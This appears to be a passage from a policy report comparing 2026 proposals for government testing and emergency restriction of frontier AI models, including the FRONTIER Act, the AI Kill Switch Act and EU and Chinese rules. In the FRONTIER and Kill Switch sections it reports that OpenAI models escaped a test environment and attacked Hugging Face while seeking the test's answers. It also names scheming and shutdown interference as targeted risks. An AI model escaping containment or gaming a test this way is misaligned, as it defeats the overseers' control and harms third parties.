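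The other essay, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), came from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. It argued that officials who can block a product will find new uses for that power. In 2022 China required internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it required security assessments of public AI services. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with the politics of a model's answers as well as its safety. Loesel feared that an American agency could likewise start by asking about cyber weapons and later ask why a model's answers contradicted federal policy.

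China's experience is evidence that such a system can expand, though American courts and a free press would make the same outcome less likely. The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June partly support him. But both concerned security, and there is no public evidence that officials have demanded political changes to a model before its release.

Loesel's alternative was fairly close to the scheme that followed. He wanted developers to give models with substantially new abilities to CAISI for a few weeks of testing before release, but without any power for the government to stop a launch. He therefore disagrees with supporters of early access mainly about who makes the final decision on release.

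### The arguments in favour

Officials make the case mostly in terms of national defence. When Gold Eagle launched, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would use frontier AI to "stay ahead of our adversaries", and Hegseth promised a "wartime footing". These statements were promotional and included no estimate of the attacks that a delay would prevent. At a House hearing on 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed was working closely with financial companies to understand how they used AI to find and patch flaws, according to Bracken. Her remarks support giving defenders good tools, but they don't show that anyone else should have to wait.

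*Schneier on Security* described Glasswing as very close to the responsible disclosure that security specialists have long asked for. In responsible disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker and gives it time to prepare a fix before telling everyone else. Holding back a model extends this practice from a single flaw to a tool that can find thousands. That makes sense, but a maker that can fix one flaw in 30 days may be unable to fix 500 in the same time.

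Anthropic also supports a staged release but admits that the approach has limits. The company said flaws are easier to find than to fix and called this "a major challenge for cybersecurity", according to The Next Web. Its warning is more credible because the backlog of unfixed flaws reflects badly on its own project.

On this evidence, delaying a model's wider release by several weeks probably does more good than harm when the model can find or exploit flaws that no widely available model can, and when the people who get it first maintain software that millions of others use. Mythos Preview met both conditions in April 2026. A model that only matches one already on sale would not meet the first, so attackers could use the existing product while the delay harmed everyone waiting for the new one.

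## What rules have Congress and other governments put forward?

Deciding whether a model meets those two conditions takes judgement, and no US statute makes anyone responsible for that decision. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Their details still matter because the new Congress will probably start from these texts.

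House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members were nowhere near a consensus. In June, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would establish CAISI by law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A statute would make the centre harder for an administration to close or reshape.

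### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the same number as in the Biden order, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A company's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

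- **Any developer of such a model** must publish a report on its risk assessments by the time it releases the model, and report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- **A large developer**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the plan.
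- **A very large developer**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The verifier would report at least every six months and would also examine models that the company uses only internally, which the 30-day scheme does not cover. It would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold unfavorable findings from officials. But officials would not test models themselves, and no model would need approval before launch.

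The government could stop a release only in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. The bill sets a timetable:

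| Days after the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for a decision, if the developer waited until day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | A final order issued at the last moment expires, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

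Developers would get protections that Anthropic did not get in June. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate to allow it. The order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restriction. At the hearing, the developer could see the information the Secretary had relied on.

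No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. The Secretary would have to send a provisional order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have applied in June, because officials could have cited concerns about foreign intelligence services, or about harm well short of $1 billion, and still used export law. An informal request like the one to OpenAI would be even harder to prevent, because declaring a request "unenforceable" changes little if officials never planned to enforce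 it.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme, but the FRONTIER Act contains little to support that office. The bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists these as minimum requirements for companies' risk plans, licensing of verifiers, and criteria for when a changed model needs a new assessment. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. If the bill had become law in December 2026, their first assessments might not have begun until mid-2028.

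The bill reached the House in the week that OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the bill, cited the escape in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But the July text includes little on containment. It requires large developers to explain how they protect model weights from theft, but not to isolate a model while testing its hacking skills. Representative Subramanyam wanted to add containment language at a committee session in September, Kelley reported. His proposal addresses a gap in the bill, since the 72-hour reporting duty would apply only after a model had escaped.

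LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress on the July bill since its referral to two House committees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. One probable obstacle is state law. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, while the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. The July bill did let states set rules for AI that their own governments buy or use, so a state could still have run a deployment review.

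### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also introduced in the U.S. House in July, takes a narrower approach. Sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. If something went wrong, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown or a milder step. The bill would not require testing before a model's release.

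The bill covers an AI system if its development used over $100 million of computing power at market prices and the company offers it to others through an API or a similar service, earning at least $500 million a year from it. CISA would revise these definitions every year. Under the initial definitions, the bill probably would not cover a model that a company kept for internal use or one whose developer only published the weights.

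Incidents that would justify an order include unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, interference with a shutdown, and a loss of control. The damage thresholds are lower than in the FRONTIER Act, but they are met only after the harm has happened. A loss of control need not have caused any damage, which gives CISA some room to act early.

The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would be covered. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test when they escaped. CISA could argue that the exclusion ended when they left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of the test, because the models were looking for the test's answers. Congress could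 easily settle this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. A developer could get before a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

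A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu pointed out that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down a dangerous system. That is the best argument for the bill, and requiring a working off switch would be useful even if CISA never issued an order. The bill had not become law by December, and CISA's staff cuts raise doubts about whether the agency could carry out its role under the bill.

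### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The oldest of these proposals is the only one with compulsory government tests. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including open-weight ones. The tests would cover the risk of losing control of a model, the use of models as weapons, and "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system.

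Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the test, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after getting an alarming report. Officials might still be able to delay a launch by asking for more material, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. The bill also has no appeal procedure, so a developer would have to rely on the general laws for suing federal agencies.

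The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the first year, the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. The bill is a sensible way to gather evidence before deciding on stronger powers, but requiring companies to give their model weights to one department would create a very attractive target for thieves. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

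The fixed 10<sup>26</sup> threshold is a weakness of both this bill and the FRONTIER Act. As training becomes more efficient, a model just below the threshold could match one that was well above it two years earlier. The Energy Department could change its definition only with Congress's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

### Tougher drafts at the end of the year

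In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also place a duty of care on AI companies, generally a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Two more proposals followed. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft was out by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time. Hashim and colleagues describe how the two differ:

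- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as in the FRONTIER Act.

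SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the new bills, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

MONITOR would turn what Conner calls de facto licensing into actual licensing. A developer might prefer this to the current arrangement if the law included published standards, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal. But the government would get a veto over models that posed no unusual danger, and a slow agency could delay every launch.

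The defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 is much less likely to create such powers. The House draft's 30-day goal for new AI systems and the related testing concern what the Pentagon itself uses, and would not let officials hold a model back from other customers. But Congress passes a defence bill every year and often attaches unrelated measures to it, so an AI bill could still pass that way.

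### A temporary power to restrict models

In August the Center for American Progress proposed that Congress consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model for a limited time. Officials would have to disclose what they had done, and the developer could challenge the restriction in court. Congress might also be able to overturn it. These safeguards would apply to both open-weight and closed models, whatever law the officials used.

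Conner, who wrote the proposal, called the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills early attempts to address some of these problems. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to his design. Its orders are temporary, and the government must publish the final ones. But it prevents judges from reviewing most provisional orders, and its limits on other powers apply only when officials cite an imminent catastrophe. Conner's version would have covered the June export controls regardless of the reason officials gave.

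The proposal doesn't specify how dangerous a model would have to be to be restricted, how long a restriction could last or how soon a court would hear the case. Whether the safeguards worked would depend on these details. A useful right to sue would let a judge examine the evidence within days, in private if it was classified, while the restriction stayed in place.

The congressional override is probably the weakest safeguard. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court has not allowed Congress to cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both houses. A better rule would end restrictions after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to extend them. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a model offline.

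### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's system is formally the closest to the American one. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gets models by agreement with their developers. It has no threshold of its own and no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch, so developers have no decision to appeal. Its influence comes from finding problems that companies want to fix. This has worked well with the leading American developers, but AISI could do little if one of them stopped cooperating.

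The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The rules apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

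Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

The Commission doesn't approve models before launch. It can evaluate a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the developer's information is inadequate or the Commission suspects a systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act's word for this is "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The developer has a right to be heard and can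 go to the EU courts.

China is the only one of the three that reviews products before the public gets them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators require both steps before launch. The rules exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

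The company first tests the service itself or hires someone to do it. A technical standard from 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Regulators then review the results and can test the service too. Many of the risks concern the content of a model's answers, including political content, so a model could probably pass while being dangerously good at hacking. The rules have no appeal procedure of their own. A company could try to sue under China's general administrative law, but the defendant would be the regulator that had to approve its next product.

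The United States could not easily copy any of these systems. China's controls on political answers would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, and Britain's cooperation with developers relies on trust that the June dispute damaged. The EU's approach is the easiest to adapt because it lets a company launch a model while giving officials a defined way to examine and withdraw it later. However, it would work poorly for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

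### Can developers share models with allied governments?

Nobody outside the process knows whether the secret August framework limits this, and Conner listed it as an open question in October. The June order does not explicitly ban this, and a developer that stays out of the voluntary scheme has made no promises under it.

The scheme could still delay an ally's access. Even if AISI counted as a trusted partner, in the earlier example it would get the model 30 days after the US government, so the two would lose a month of comparing results. ONCD might also refuse to clear it.

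Export controls are a more serious barrier because they are compulsory. The June order against Anthropic would have covered British government testers too. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, but the model already had outside users and officials had not finished the framework. That test therefore doesn't show what a developer may share before release today.

A strict ban would also put American companies in conflict with EU law. The European Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market, through an API or even its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. If US law forbade compliance, the developer might have to pay the fine or withdraw the model. An explicit exception for allied governments' testers would avoid this conflict and let the United States benefit from their findings.

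### The systems compared

| System | Models covered | Who tests | Can officials stop a release? | Appeal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US early-access scheme | Those above a secret threshold for hacking ability | The NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Not under the scheme, but the government has used export controls | None | In force, with the framework secret |
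| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers, plus licensed verifiers at the largest | Only in an emergency | A hearing, then a federal court after a final order | Not passed; Trahan has revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing, with high revenue | Nobody before release | No, but CISA could order a shutdown after an incident | A petition to the Secretary, or the D.C. Circuit | Not passed |
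| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The Energy Department | Only if the developer doesn't take part | None in the bill | Not passed |
| Britain | Those that AISI and developers agree on | AISI | No | Not needed | Operating |
| European Union | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers, and the Commission if it chooses | Not in advance, but the Commission can seek withdrawal | EU courts | Enforceable since August 2026 |
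| China | Public services that could influence opinion | Companies, then regulators | Yes | No special procedure | In force since 2023 |

President Trump did not rule out all AI regulation in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

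The president could probably accept a narrow emergency power more easily than the licensing in the MONITOR Act. But even a narrow law might limit what his officials can now do through export controls and private requests, which would give him another reason to oppose it. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both the House and the Senate to override him.
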